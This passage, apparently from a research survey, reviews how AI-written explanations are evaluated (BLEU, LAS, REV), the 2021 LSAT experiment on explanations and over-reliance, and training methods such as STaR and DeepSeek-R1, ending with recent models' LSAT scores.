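| Explains the premise instead of the hypothesis | 6% | 4% |

One rejected explanation concerns men working beside a train. The hypothesis is that tall humans are working, and the new fact is that the men can easily touch the top of the train. The model's explanation was that touching the top of the train implies that they are working. This follows the usual template but misses that reaching so high suggests the men are tall.

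### Word overlap with a reference

The easiest way to score an explanation is to compare its wording with a reference explanation written by a person. The usual measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the words and two- to four-word sequences in the generated text also appear in the reference.

The Veltrin question shows how badly this scoring can fail. Suppose the reference is "Passing is needed for approval, not enough for it." A model that reversed the logic might write "Passing is enough for approval, not needed for it." All nine of its words are in the reference, and so are six of its eight word pairs. Fewer of the longer sequences match, but the correct explanation "A drug can pass the trial and still be refused" shares no words with the reference.

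A reference explanation also covers only one of the possible reasons. *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) gives the example of a premise that a man is standing on a motorbike and a hypothesis that a man is sitting in a car. These contradict each other because a man cannot both stand and sit, and also because a motorbike is not a car. Both explanations are valid, but a score based on one would penalise the other.

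On e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues compared one human-written explanation of each sentence pair with two others and got a BLEU score of 22.5. Their answer-first model scored 22.4, although about two thirds of its explanations were wrong. Narang and colleagues' model scored 33.7, well above the human score. They attribute such results to the model picking up superficial features of the reference texts, not to it explaining better than people do.

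In Brahman and colleagues' experiment, BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference explanations, ranked two models in the wrong order. A version of GPT-2 scored 33.0, although crowd workers accepted under 5% of its explanations. The model with the 160 successes scored 13.2. This was a somewhat unfair test of BLEU, because the references came from automatic sources and were often poor.

### Human ratings and label leakage

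Researchers therefore had people judge the explanations, usually in small samples. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that work on e-SNLI typically compared 50 to 100 explanations by hand. Narang and colleagues had five raters judge each of 100 explanations, and counted an explanation as good if most of the raters thought it supported the label. By this standard, 90% of the model's explanations were good, compared with 78% of the human-written ones.

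The raters judged whether the explanation supported the model's label, so an explanation of a wrong label could pass. Such ratings mainly measure plausibility, and an explanation can seem plausible because it reveals the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage. They estimate that about 97% of the human-written explanations in e-SNLI leak the label. When they asked crowd workers to rate explanations on a five-point scale, leakage predicted the ratings better than anything else they measured.

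Leakage is not a fault in itself, as Hase and colleagues point out. An explanation of an LSAT answer may well end with "which is option A". But leakage makes it hard to tell whether the rest of the explanation contributed anything. Their measure, LAS, uses a second model as an observer that tries to predict the first model's answer. It records how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy, separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that don't, and averages the two gains:

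LAS = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Because both groups count equally, a model cannot score well just by leaking the answer in nearly every explanation. On e-SNLI, human-written explanations scored 4.3 percentage points. Explanations generated in four different ways scored from −15.8 to 6.7, although their BLEU scores were all between 19 and 21. A negative score means that the explanations made the observer worse at predicting the answer. On both datasets tested, models that had the answer available when generating the explanation scored higher than those that did not.

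### REV: how much an explanation adds

An explanation that merely restates the answer can still help an observer to predict it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, designed a score to discount such restatements. For each question, they combine the question and the answer into a plain sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluating model receives only this restating sentence, and another receives the sentence and the explanation. Each gives a probability for the answer, and the score is the difference between the logarithms:

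REV = log p(answer, given restatement and explanation) − log p(answer, given restatement)

Suppose option A of the Veltrin question has a probability of 0.40 with the restatement alone and 0.80 with a good explanation added. With natural logarithms, REV is log(0.80/0.40), or about 0.69. An explanation that repeats the restatement leaves the probability at 0.40 and scores 0. One that supports a different option and lowers the probability to 0.10 scores log(0.10/0.40), or about −1.39.

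Chen and colleagues scored human-written explanations on four datasets, along with explanations from a model that had received the correct answer. The figures in brackets show how many times more probable the explanation typically made the answer, again assuming natural logarithms:

| Dataset | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz (cause and effect) | 1.39 (4.0) | 1.37 (3.9) |
| ECQA (commonsense) | 0.79 (2.2) | 0.78 (2.2) |
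| CoS-E (commonsense) | 0.24 (1.3) | 0.41 (1.5) |
| e-SNLI | 0.08 (1.1) | 0.01 (1.0) |

ECQA and CoS-E use the same kind of question, but the explanations in CoS-E are often careless and get lower REV scores. Chen and colleagues attribute the very low scores on e-SNLI to templates. The method may also contribute, because the restatement already contains the answer. If the restatement alone gives the answer a probability of 0.95, even a perfect explanation cannot score more than 0.05.

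On 230 questions from ECQA, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human judges did. LAS reversed the order of two of them.

### False explanations with high scores

REV measures support for whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. In the Veltrin example, an explanation for the wrong option, B, might raise that option's probability from 0.30 to 0.75. The explanation would then score 0.92, higher than the sound explanation for A.

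Chen and colleagues saw a similar result when they added noise to a model's input until it made mistakes. One question asked what is likely to happen if you do housework all day. The model first answered "get tired", which is correct, and its explanation scored 1.36. With more noise, it answered "backache", which it defined as "the state of being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line", and this explanation scored 1.33. The explanation for the correct answer was hardly better than a restatement, so REV also does not reliably give restatements low scores.

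The same problem affects comparisons between models. Chen and colleagues used REV to score explanations that two large language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's explanations had the higher average score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. The researchers acknowledge that REV ignores whether an explanation is factually true, and recommend using it alongside accuracy.

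Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, proposed two other information measures, which apply to highlights as well as written explanations. "Relevance" is the information that an explanation shares with the input, and "informativeness" is the information it shares with the answer. Informativeness is the drop in uncertainty about the answer once the explanation is known:

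informativeness = H(answer) − H(answer, given the explanation)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With three equally common labels, it starts at log 3, or about 1.10, so an explanation that completely reveals the label scores 1.10. Unlike REV, this measure does not penalize restating the answer, so a template that gives away the label can get the maximum score.

A false explanation can still make clear which label it supports. In an example from Zhao and Vydiswaran, the premise is that a man is playing the drums, and the hypothesis is that a man is playing a musical instrument. The premise entails the hypothesis, but a model asked to argue for contradiction wrote: "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument."

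## The 2021 LSAT experiment with expert-written explanations

A well-written argument for a wrong answer does harm only if people believe it, and automatic scores don't measure whether they do. Bansal and colleagues tested this by having people judge beer reviews, judge book reviews and answer LSAT questions. On the LSAT task, most participants saw a model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw a short written argument for the answer. Bansal and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy from adding the arguments to the answer and confidence.

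### Why earlier studies could not show complementary performance

Several earlier experiments had reported that explanations helped people decide. Bansal and colleagues reviewed them and found that people with a model and its explanations did better than people alone, but worse than the model alone. Lai and colleagues' study of fake hotel reviews is one example. The table has four more, including one on nutrition. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a dissertation with a chapter on the LSAT experiment, added the nutrition study to the list.

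| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income bracket (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Predicting house prices (average error, lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When the model is this much more accurate than people, an explanation can seem useful just because it leads them to accept the model's answers. A participant in the hotel-review study could have raised their accuracy from about 51% to 87% by copying every answer from the model.

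Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons why no team beat its model. People may have made nearly all the mistakes the model made, plus many of their own, so they had little chance of correcting it. The systems may also have given people too little information, since someone who sees an answer but not how confident the model is may always trust it or never trust it. They mention one probable exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations, but that study did not compare explanations with something simpler, such as showing only the book's title or the system's rating.

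### Matching the model to the people

The researchers chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. The model was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained further on ReClor. It answered 13 of the 20 LSAT questions (65%) correctly. In a pilot study, people working alone averaged 67%.

The researchers took the questions from a printed preparation book because participants in their pilot, which used online practice exams, could cheat by searching for the answers. They checked that the book's questions were hard to find online and absent from the model's training data. They used 20 questions, compared with 50 reviews in each of the other tasks, because LSAT questions took longer and more could have tired participants.

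Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to be in the United States, have at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%, and answer two screening questions correctly. The researchers excluded anyone whose median response time was under three seconds.

Participants earned $0.50 for taking part, $0.30 for each correct answer and $0.25 for a survey at the end. They could also earn a bonus of $1, $2 or $3 for an overall accuracy of 30%, 50% or 85%. Someone who copied all the model's answers would earn the $2 bonus, but the $3 bonus required 17 correct answers, four more than the model had. Participants therefore had a financial reason to look for its mistakes. On average, they spent 16 minutes and earned $6.30.

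Researchers could not easily repeat this match with current models. In Ku's tests on the 50 logical reasoning questions of an official LSAT, GPT-5 answered 96% correctly on its first attempt, and four other models scored between 90% and 98%. If readers corrected half the mistakes of a model that is right 96% of the time, they would still have to accept about 98% of its right answers to match its accuracy.

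### How many people took part

The published recruitment figures for the LSAT task are inconsistent. Bansal and colleagues write that 508 people participated and that 35% of them passed the screening and completed the task, leaving 100 people in each condition. But 35% of 508 is about 178, or about 36 for each of the five conditions.

Most likely, 508 people remained after screening. That would give about 100 per condition, and if 35% passed, about 1,450 people must have started. The figures for beer reviews have the same problem. The paper reports that 84% of 566 recruits passed, which would leave 475, but it also reports at least 93 people in each of six conditions, which requires at least 558. The recruitment totals therefore seem to count only people who had already passed. Bansal repeats the figures unchanged but links to the experiment's public data, which should resolve the discrepancy.

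### An argument for every option

For the reviews, the researchers compared LIME's highlights with ones a team member chose by hand. For the LSAT questions, they found no automated method that produced reasonable written explanations, so they used explanations written by people.

The preparation book explained why each correct answer was correct, and one of the researchers condensed these explanations to at most two sentences. The book did not explain the other options, so the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each, matching the tone and brevity of the condensed explanations. The 20 questions had four options each, so 20 explanations came from the book and 60 from the researchers.

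"Expert-written" means something different depending on whether the model was right. When it was right, the participant read a shortened version of a published explanation. When it was wrong, the participant read an argument that a researcher had to write for an option they knew was wrong. Such an argument can be plausible but not valid. The explanations shared a uniform style, which removed one clue that might have helped participants identify the wrong answers.

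None of the explanations was faithful, because RoBERTa supplied the answer and the confidence, and the text had no connection to how the model had arrived at either. Participants saw the text as part of the advice from an AI called "Marvin". The experiment therefore tested whether people can judge an answer from a polished argument for it, not whether they can learn anything from a model's own reasoning.

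### The five conditions

Each participant was in one condition for all 20 questions. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% to the four options of the Veltrin question, so that A is its answer and B is the runner-up.

| Condition | What the participant would see |
|---|---|
| Unassisted | The question alone |
| Answer and confidence | A, with a confidence of 73% |
| Top-one explanation | The same, with an argument for A |
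| Top-two explanation | The same, with an argument for A and another for B |
| Adaptive explanation | Arguments for both A and B if confidence is below a threshold, otherwise only for A |

The confidence is 73% instead of 64% because, as Bansal notes, the LSAT display rescaled the top two probabilities to add up to 100%. The displayed confidence could therefore never fall below 50%. If the model were almost guessing, with probabilities of 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, the screen would show about 52%. With four options, a reader could take that to mean the model was far better than chance.

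The adaptive condition came from a pilot study in which 150 people judged beer reviews. Explaining only the model's answer made people more likely to follow it, even when it was wrong. Explaining both possible answers reduced this effect but was less helpful when the model was right. The adaptive version was meant to combine the advantages of both by explaining the alternative only when the model was unsure. The threshold for the reviews was the model's median confidence, about 89%, so half of them had explanations for both answers.

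The researchers put all the model's advice on the right of the screen, beside the LSAT question, to discourage people from following it blindly. Participants could read the question and choose an answer before looking at the advice, but they did not have to.

### The effect on accuracy

Seeing only the model's answer and confidence raised participants' accuracy by 20.1% relative to unassisted participants. Complementary performance did not require explanations, since all four groups that had the model's help, including the one that saw only the answer and confidence, were more accurate than both the model and the unassisted group.

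The 20.1% gain is relative, so it is smaller than 20 percentage points. It implies that unassisted participants in the main study did worse than those in the pilot. If they had scored 67%, as in the pilot, the group shown the model's answer and confidence would have reached 80%, but the axis of Bansal's chart of LSAT accuracy ends at 75%. For that group to fall between the model's 65% and the end of the chart, unassisted participants must have scored roughly 54% to 62%, which puts the gain at about 11 to 13 percentage points. The model was also somewhat more accurate than the people it was supposed to match, so following its answers could explain part of the gain. It could not explain all of it, because a group that always followed the model would have scored exactly 65%.

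Adding explanations made no significant difference. In the tests below, z is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard error of that difference. Significance usually requires a z of at least about 2, and the threshold is higher here because the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

| LSAT comparison | z | p |
|---|---|---|
| Top-one explanation and answer with confidence | 0.427 | 0.64 |
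| Adaptive explanation and answer with confidence | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Top-one and top-two explanation | 0.42 | 0.68 |

(The first p-value should be about 0.67 for that z, which does not affect the result.)

Bansal and colleagues had predicted that top-one explanations would do about as well as confidence alone, and the result is consistent with this. But finding no difference between two groups does not prove that they are equal. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce on 20 questions, the difference between two groups of 100 has a margin of error of about 3 points in either direction. With 36 people per group, the margin would be nearly 5 points. A large benefit from these explanations is therefore unlikely, but a gain of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

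### When the model was right and when it was wrong

The small overall difference combines two opposite effects. Compared with the answer and confidence alone, top-one explanations made participants more accurate on the questions the model got right and less accurate on those it got wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations increased blind trust. They cite a 1991 review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, which found that explaining a claim makes people more likely to believe it. They add that listeners agree even when the explanation is wrong.

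Since the model was right on 13 of the 20 questions, an average gain of 3 points on those would offset an average loss of about 5.6 points on the other seven.

The evidence for blind trust is weaker than the evidence on overall accuracy, because the researchers report no significance test for the two opposite effects, and the effects did not appear on every task. For book reviews, top-one explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that people found most of the model's mistakes on these reviews obvious and so learned to rely on it less. On the LSAT and beer tasks, people struggled with many of the examples that the model got right, which helps explain why its answers were useful there and perhaps why people were readier to believe its explanations.

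When the model's confidence was low, adaptive explanations showed people arguments for two answers, which made them less likely to follow the model on all three tasks. Team accuracy did not rise significantly, however. As Bansal and colleagues point out, people who distrust an answer still have to find the right one, and they have to notice when the model is confident but wrong.

Finding the right answer is harder on the LSAT than on reviews. A review is either positive or negative, so rejecting a wrong label leaves only the right one, but rejecting a wrong LSAT answer leaves three options. If the right option is the model's second choice, top-two explanations let the participant compare a valid argument with an invalid one. If it is the model's third or fourth choice, both arguments are invalid, and choosing the more convincing one leads to a wrong answer.

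### What participants said about the model

Participants rated the model as more useful when its answers came with more text. On the LSAT task, 45% of those who saw only the answer and confidence found its assistance useful, compared with 63% for adaptive explanations and 66% for top-two explanations. Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because they had not planned hypotheses about ratings. Still, the ratings rose by about 20 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who relied on user satisfaction would have concluded that the explanations worked.

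In the survey, participants also described how they had used Marvin's information. For each task, the researchers sampled 30 replies from every condition with a model and sorted them by strategy. Only 11% of LSAT participants said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 30% for book reviews. People more often looked at the model's answer before reading the text on the reviews, while on the LSAT they more often decided on their own answer and then checked the model's. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the separate panel for the advice.

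Few people described using an explanation to check whether the model was right. Among those who mentioned using explanations, 17% described checking the model this way for reviews, but only 2% did for LSAT questions. The researchers suggest the rate was lower for the LSAT because it is harder, so checking takes more effort. Most of the others said they had added the model's reasoning to their own. One "read the Marvin rationale and weighed it against my intuition and understanding".

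The LSAT task had three conditions with explanations, so at most 90 of the sampled replies came from participants who saw any, and 2% of 90 is fewer than two people. The question was also open-ended, so someone could have checked every argument and answered only that Marvin was helpful. The replies suggest that checking was uncommon, but they are not enough to estimate how often it happened.

Participants mentioned the model's confidence about equally often whether or not they saw explanations. Across all three tasks, 90 of the 409 usable replies mentioned it, and 24 gave a threshold above which the participant was more likely to accept the answer. The researchers infer that confidence was the main information people used. If so, the explanations had to improve on information people already found useful.

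### Whether explanations should inform or convince

Bansal and colleagues recommend that explanations be "informative, instead of just convincing". Ideally, an explanation would make sense when the model is right and arouse suspicion when it is wrong. The recommendation is reasonable, but the LSAT experiment did not test it, because every explanation argued for an option and no group saw one written to help readers find a mistake. The result may show that written explanations in general lead people to accept wrong answers, or only that people find it hard to resist arguments written to support those answers.

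To separate these possibilities, a researcher could give two groups the same wrong answer with different explanations. For option B of the Veltrin question, a persuasive explanation might be:

> The argument treats a safety trial as necessary for approval when it is only sufficient, since a drug could be approved on other grounds.

An informative explanation of the same answer might be:

> The first sentence is taken to mean that every drug that passes a safety trial is approved. On that reading, passing is enough for approval, but the argument treats it as necessary.

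Both explanations are invalid. The first leaves out the misreading and contains a general remark about approval instead, while the second states the misreading, so a reader can compare it with the passage and reject the answer. If readers rejected B more often after the second explanation, that would be direct evidence for the recommendation.

RoBERTa could not have supplied the second kind, since it only scored the options. Even an explanation that comes from the model's own behaviour may not expose a mistake. The researchers had hoped that LIME's highlights on reviews would look odd when the model was wrong, but an informal analysis showed that the highlights usually included some plausible justification for the wrong label.

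The experiment also did not measure how much explanations help people who would otherwise see only an answer, as users of a chatbot often do. Every group with explanations also saw the model's confidence, and so did the group they were compared with. Bansal and colleagues chose this baseline because most models can report a confidence, and any explanation should add something to it. Cohen and colleagues later reused these explanations in an experiment whose baseline was an answer without the model's confidence.

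The small number of questions matters most for the claim about blind trust. The model was wrong on only seven of the 20 questions, so the evidence on over-reliance in the top-one condition comes from seven arguments, all written by the researchers. One or two unusually persuasive arguments could account for much of the harm. Recruiting more people would not solve this, because they would read the same seven arguments. The significance tests have a similar limit. They compare groups of people on a fixed set of questions, so they give little indication of how the results would change with a different 20.

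### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the 2021 experiment, argues that an explanation produces complementary performance only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. This is a more specific requirement than being informative. For example, if the question is whether a maze has a way out, a model can draw the path. Finding the path may take a long time, but checking that it crosses no walls is quick. On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation is faithful, as long as the reader can check it.

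Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and classify the LSAT explanations among those that do not enable verification. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, but test takers must choose the *best* option, and an argument supporting one option leaves the reader to examine the rest. The same problem would arise if the maze had three exits and the question were which one has the shortest path from the start. Drawing the path to one exit would prove that it is reachable, but not that the other two are farther away.

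Their list fits the theory. All five results they classify as enabling verification showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did as well without explanations. But they classified the results by their own judgement, and the list includes no measurement of how quickly or accurately people could check an answer, so knowing the results may have influenced the classification.

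Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each of the maze's three exits would produce complementary performance. The LSAT equivalent would be to explain all four options. The 2021 researchers had already written an argument for each option, but no condition showed more than two. Showing all four might not have been enough, because although anyone can compare the lengths of three paths, a reader cannot tell from the four arguments alone which one is valid. The reader would also need to know what is wrong with the other three, as in LSAC's explanations of its sample questions.

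## Language models that write their own justifications (2022 to 2026)

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had to write most of their LSAT explanations themselves. Large language models made this unnecessary because they can explain an LSAT answer when given an instruction or a few worked examples, without training on LSAT explanations.

These models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text, which rewards likely sentences whether or not they are valid. *Position* (2025) discusses a model at this stage that completes the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," with "Ann had lunch". This is the same invalid inference as in the Veltrin argument. According to the paper, calling it a reasoning error is misleading, because the same internal circuits produce the model's valid conclusions and its training did not aim at validity.

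### Reasoning before the answer, after it, or about every option

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on the text so far. It therefore matters whether the answer or the explanation comes first.

In **chain of thought**, the model reasons first and answers last. In 2022, researchers found that a few examples with written-out reasoning, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step", made models more accurate on many reasoning tasks. On the Veltrin question, a model might write:

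> The first premise makes passing a trial necessary for approval. Inferring "Veltrin is approved" from "Veltrin has passed" confuses this necessary condition with a sufficient one, so the answer is A.

When the model writes the answer letter, the three sentences before it are part of its input and can influence the choice. Faithfulness tests are needed to check whether they do.

In **answer-then-justify**, the letter comes first:

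> A. The argument treats passing a trial as enough for approval, but the first premise says only that approved drugs have passed one.

An explanation written after the answer can be just as valid as one written before it, but it cannot have affected the answer. *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?* (2024) asked for the answer first, adding "and also explain why" to its questions. The paper calls this method chain of thought, so readers cannot tell from that name alone whether the answer or the explanation came first.

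In **per-option justification**, the model examines every option before choosing:

> A fits because the argument treats passing as sufficient when the premise makes it only necessary. B would need a premise that passing guarantees approval, and there is none. C fails because the gap would remain even if trials were perfectly reliable. D fails because the argument applies a rule to one drug rather than inferring a rule from it. The answer is A.

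An explanation that also rules out the wrong options gives the reader the most to check. *CLR-Bench* (2024), a test of college-level reasoning, requires explanations of multiple-choice answers to cover the wrong options as well as the right one. A model can still meet such a requirement with empty phrases like "Option B is incorrect", so *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts only the alternatives a model rules out for a specific reason. The passage above rules out three by that rule.

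Reasoning before answering can make a model's probabilities less useful to readers. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models became more confident when they reasoned first, and that their confidence rose more when the answer was wrong.

### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on its own explanations. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers but only about ten written explanations to start from:

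1. Show the model the worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the reasoning that ended in the right answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the right option in the prompt and ask again. Keep the new reasoning if it ends in that option.
4. Train the original model on everything kept, leaving out the hints from step 3.
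5. Repeat with the newly trained model until accuracy stops rising.

GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, correctly answered 36.6% of the five-option questions in CommonsenseQA when prompted with worked examples. Training it to give answers without reasoning raised its accuracy to 60.0%, and training it with STaR raised its accuracy to 72.5%, about the same as a version of GPT-3 thirty times the size of GPT-J.

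The filter in step 2 looks only at the answer. In the notation of Zelikman and colleagues, the model first draws some reasoning r for a question x and then an answer y, so that

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning. Training raises the expected value of a reward that is 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. The quality of r does not appear in the reward, and counts only if better reasoning leads to right answers more often.

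How well this works depends on how easy it is to guess. Suppose a model reasons validly on 40% of questions, always answering those correctly, and guesses on the rest. The share of invalid reasoning among what the filter keeps would be:

| Type of question | Chance of a lucky guess | Invalid share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 1% | 1.5% |
| Four options | 25% | 27% |
| True or false | 50% | 43% |

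Zelikman and colleagues noted that in arithmetic, a mistake in the working nearly always led to a wrong result, while on CommonsenseQA a model could be right a fifth of the time by chance. They call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem for questions that are easy to guess. They also tried to collect more reasoning by making the model's output more random, but this produced more correct answers reached through wrong reasoning, and consistently worse models.

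Step 3 raises a different problem. If the model chose B on the Veltrin question, it would be told that A is right and then write an argument for A. The argument might be valid, but the model would be trained on it as if it had used that argument to reach A unaided, which it had not.

In a small test, 20 crowd workers ranked explanations of correctly answered questions by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones. The human-written explanations came from CoS-E, which contains many careless ones, and Zelikman and colleagues do not take the result as a sign that STaR explains answers as well as people can. The faults they found in STaR's explanations included remarks on the topic that gave no reason for the answer, and claims that the question implied the answer without saying how. Brahman and colleagues' 2020 templates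 also had the second fault.

### Reinforcement learning on answers

Later models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with two simple rewards that do not depend on what the reasoning says. One is for a correct final answer, and the other is for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags.

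For each question, the model writes 16 responses, and the training method compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that all 16 responses to the Veltrin question have the right format and four choose A, the right answer. If a right answer earns one point more than a wrong one, each of the four has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. One of the four might explain the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions, and another might choose A on the mistaken ground that it is the longest option. Both have the same advantage, so training makes both kinds of reasoning more likely.

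Rewarding correct answers can indirectly improve reasoning, because faulty reasoning should fail more often than valid reasoning over many questions and so be rewarded less. The effect can be large. During training, the first DeepSeek model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition and began to check its work and try alternatives without specific instruction. However, competition problems are hard to guess. On multiple-choice questions, a model can keep using a shortcut that usually works, like the models that answered ReClor questions from the options alone in 2020.

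The reward also did not depend on how clearly the model wrote. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

Developers can reward the reasoning itself if they have a way to grade it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one model as a grader to find faults in mathematical proofs, and used its judgements to train another model to write better proofs. A further check reduced the number of faults the grader invented. Applying this method to LSAT explanations would require a grader that can recognise a valid informal argument.

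### Whether models that choose correctly know the reasons

Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, tested directly whether models that answer ReClor questions understand why the options are right or wrong. They built their dataset, RULE, in four stages:

1. Crowd workers who had passed two qualification tests wrote one sentence for each option of 1,200 ReClor questions, giving the reason it was right or wrong. This produced 4,800 reasons.
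2. Other workers saw one reason at a time and had to match it to its option. This removed reasons vague enough to fit several options and left 3,828.
3. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, turned each option into a further question asking why that option was right or wrong. The four reasons for the original question served as the possible answers, with "None of the above choices" replacing a reason that had failed the matching test.
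4. Three workers answered each further question, and the researchers dropped those that people could not answer reliably.

The finished dataset has 943 original questions and 3,003 further ones, of which 785 concern right options and 2,218 concern wrong ones.

In one original question, Trisha says that families are declining and must return to traditional values, and Jerod replies that we should leave what is good enough alone. The right option is that they disagree over whether the family is adequate as it is. A wrong option is that they disagree over whether it is "no longer traditional". The further question asks why this option is wrong. The correct reason is that both speakers agree that the family is no longer traditional, which someone could fail to notice and still pick the right option.

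The results below are percentages. The last column counts an original question only if the person or model answered it and all its further questions correctly.

| | Original questions | Why the right option is right | Why wrong options are wrong | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.5 | 93.0 | 78.9 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, five examples | 80.3 | 90.0 | 49.4 | 17.7 |
| InstructGPT, five examples | 71.8 | 88.4 | 57.1 | 18.2 |
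| Flan-UL2, no examples | 56.2 | 84.5 | 59.1 | 14.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on ReClor | 66.0 | 56.1 | 25.0 | 2.4 |

LLaMA 2, the best model on the original questions, was almost as good as people at identifying why the right option was right, but nearly 30 points behind them at identifying why wrong options were wrong. People also did worse on the wrong options, but by 14 points, compared with 41 for LLaMA 2. DeBERTa, which had trained on thousands of ReClor questions, did no better on wrong options than random guessing among four reasons.

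InstructGPT did little better on the further questions when it had answered the original question correctly. In those cases, it got all the further questions right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for people.

Questions about wrong options tend to contain a "not", which might have made them harder for the models. To check this, Kawabata and Sugawara dropped the further question and had InstructGPT match an option directly to its reason. It chose the correct reason for 89.7% of right options and 31.5% of wrong ones, so negation was not the main problem. The model may have tended to choose whichever reason supported the right option. A model that always did so would score 100% on right options and 0% on wrong ones, without understanding either.

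Other results also suggest that InstructGPT made little use of reasons against an option. Its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 91.4% when the researchers added the human-written reason for the right option to the original question, but fell to 66.0% when they added the reasons against the wrong options instead. Chain-of-thought prompting also lowered accuracy, from 71.8% to 67.8%, although the worked examples in the prompt explained only the right option.

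InstructGPT also wrote its own reasons for 50 options, which is harder than choosing a reason from a list. The researchers compared each one with a human-written reason, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human-written reason for 35 of the options. The model's reasons were convincing when the passage stated the point, but they often missed unstated points, which assumption questions test.

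One weakness of the dataset is that InstructGPT, when its prompt included examples of the further questions, answered them about as well without the passage (70.5%) as with it (70.1%). It may have been matching the wording of the question to that of the reasons, so the scores for right options in particular may overstate how well models understood the arguments.

### Results from newer models

These models are now several generations old, and there appear to be no published RULE scores for newer ones. Evidence from similar tests is mixed. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which models again had trouble explaining why wrong options were wrong. *HyperLogic* (2026) tested current models on difficult Chinese logic puzzles, many of which require listing every case that the rules allow. Missing valid cases or adding invalid ones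 accounted for 50% to 64% of each model's errors, and misread rules were much less common. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol missed valid cases at least 2.4 times as often as it added invalid ones. Listing cases differs from explaining why an option fails, but both require a model to work through possibilities that it might otherwise skip.

Explanations can also read well but be weak at justification. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), two experts graded a language model's explanations of the next step in a logic proof. The explanations averaged 3.90 out of 4 for consistency and 3.09 for clarity, but 2.24 for justification and 1.66 for relating the step to an intermediate goal. When a language model graded them using the same criteria, its scores for the last two were too high. Automatic grading may therefore miss the faults that matter most to someone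 checking an argument.

### A perfect LSAT score

Ku tested eight reasoning models released in 2025 on the April 2025 LSAT. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, or "thinking", before it replies to the user. The test has 77 questions, 50 in logical reasoning and 27 in reading comprehension. LSAC published it after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised it.

Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions correctly when simply asked for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 did so under two other prompts, but neither model was perfect every time. Kimi missed one question under one alternative prompt and three under the other. GPT-5 missed one question, which still converts to the top score of 180.

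In one prompt, Ku told the models to identify premises and conclusions and to give a reason for eliminating each wrong option. In another, Ku told them to reply with a single letter. On a larger set of 1,037 older questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between these prompts for any of the eight models, probably because the models had already reasoned in their thinking before they replied.

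Ku could turn the thinking off in only two models:

| Model | 77 new questions, with thinking | Without | 633 older logical reasoning questions, with thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 93.5% | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 97.9% | 94.0% |

The largest loss, nearly 8 points, amounts to six questions out of 77. Both models' losses on the older questions are statistically significant, but GPT-5's four-question loss on the new test is not. Claude's loss on the older questions was almost entirely in logical reasoning, with no real change in reading comprehension.

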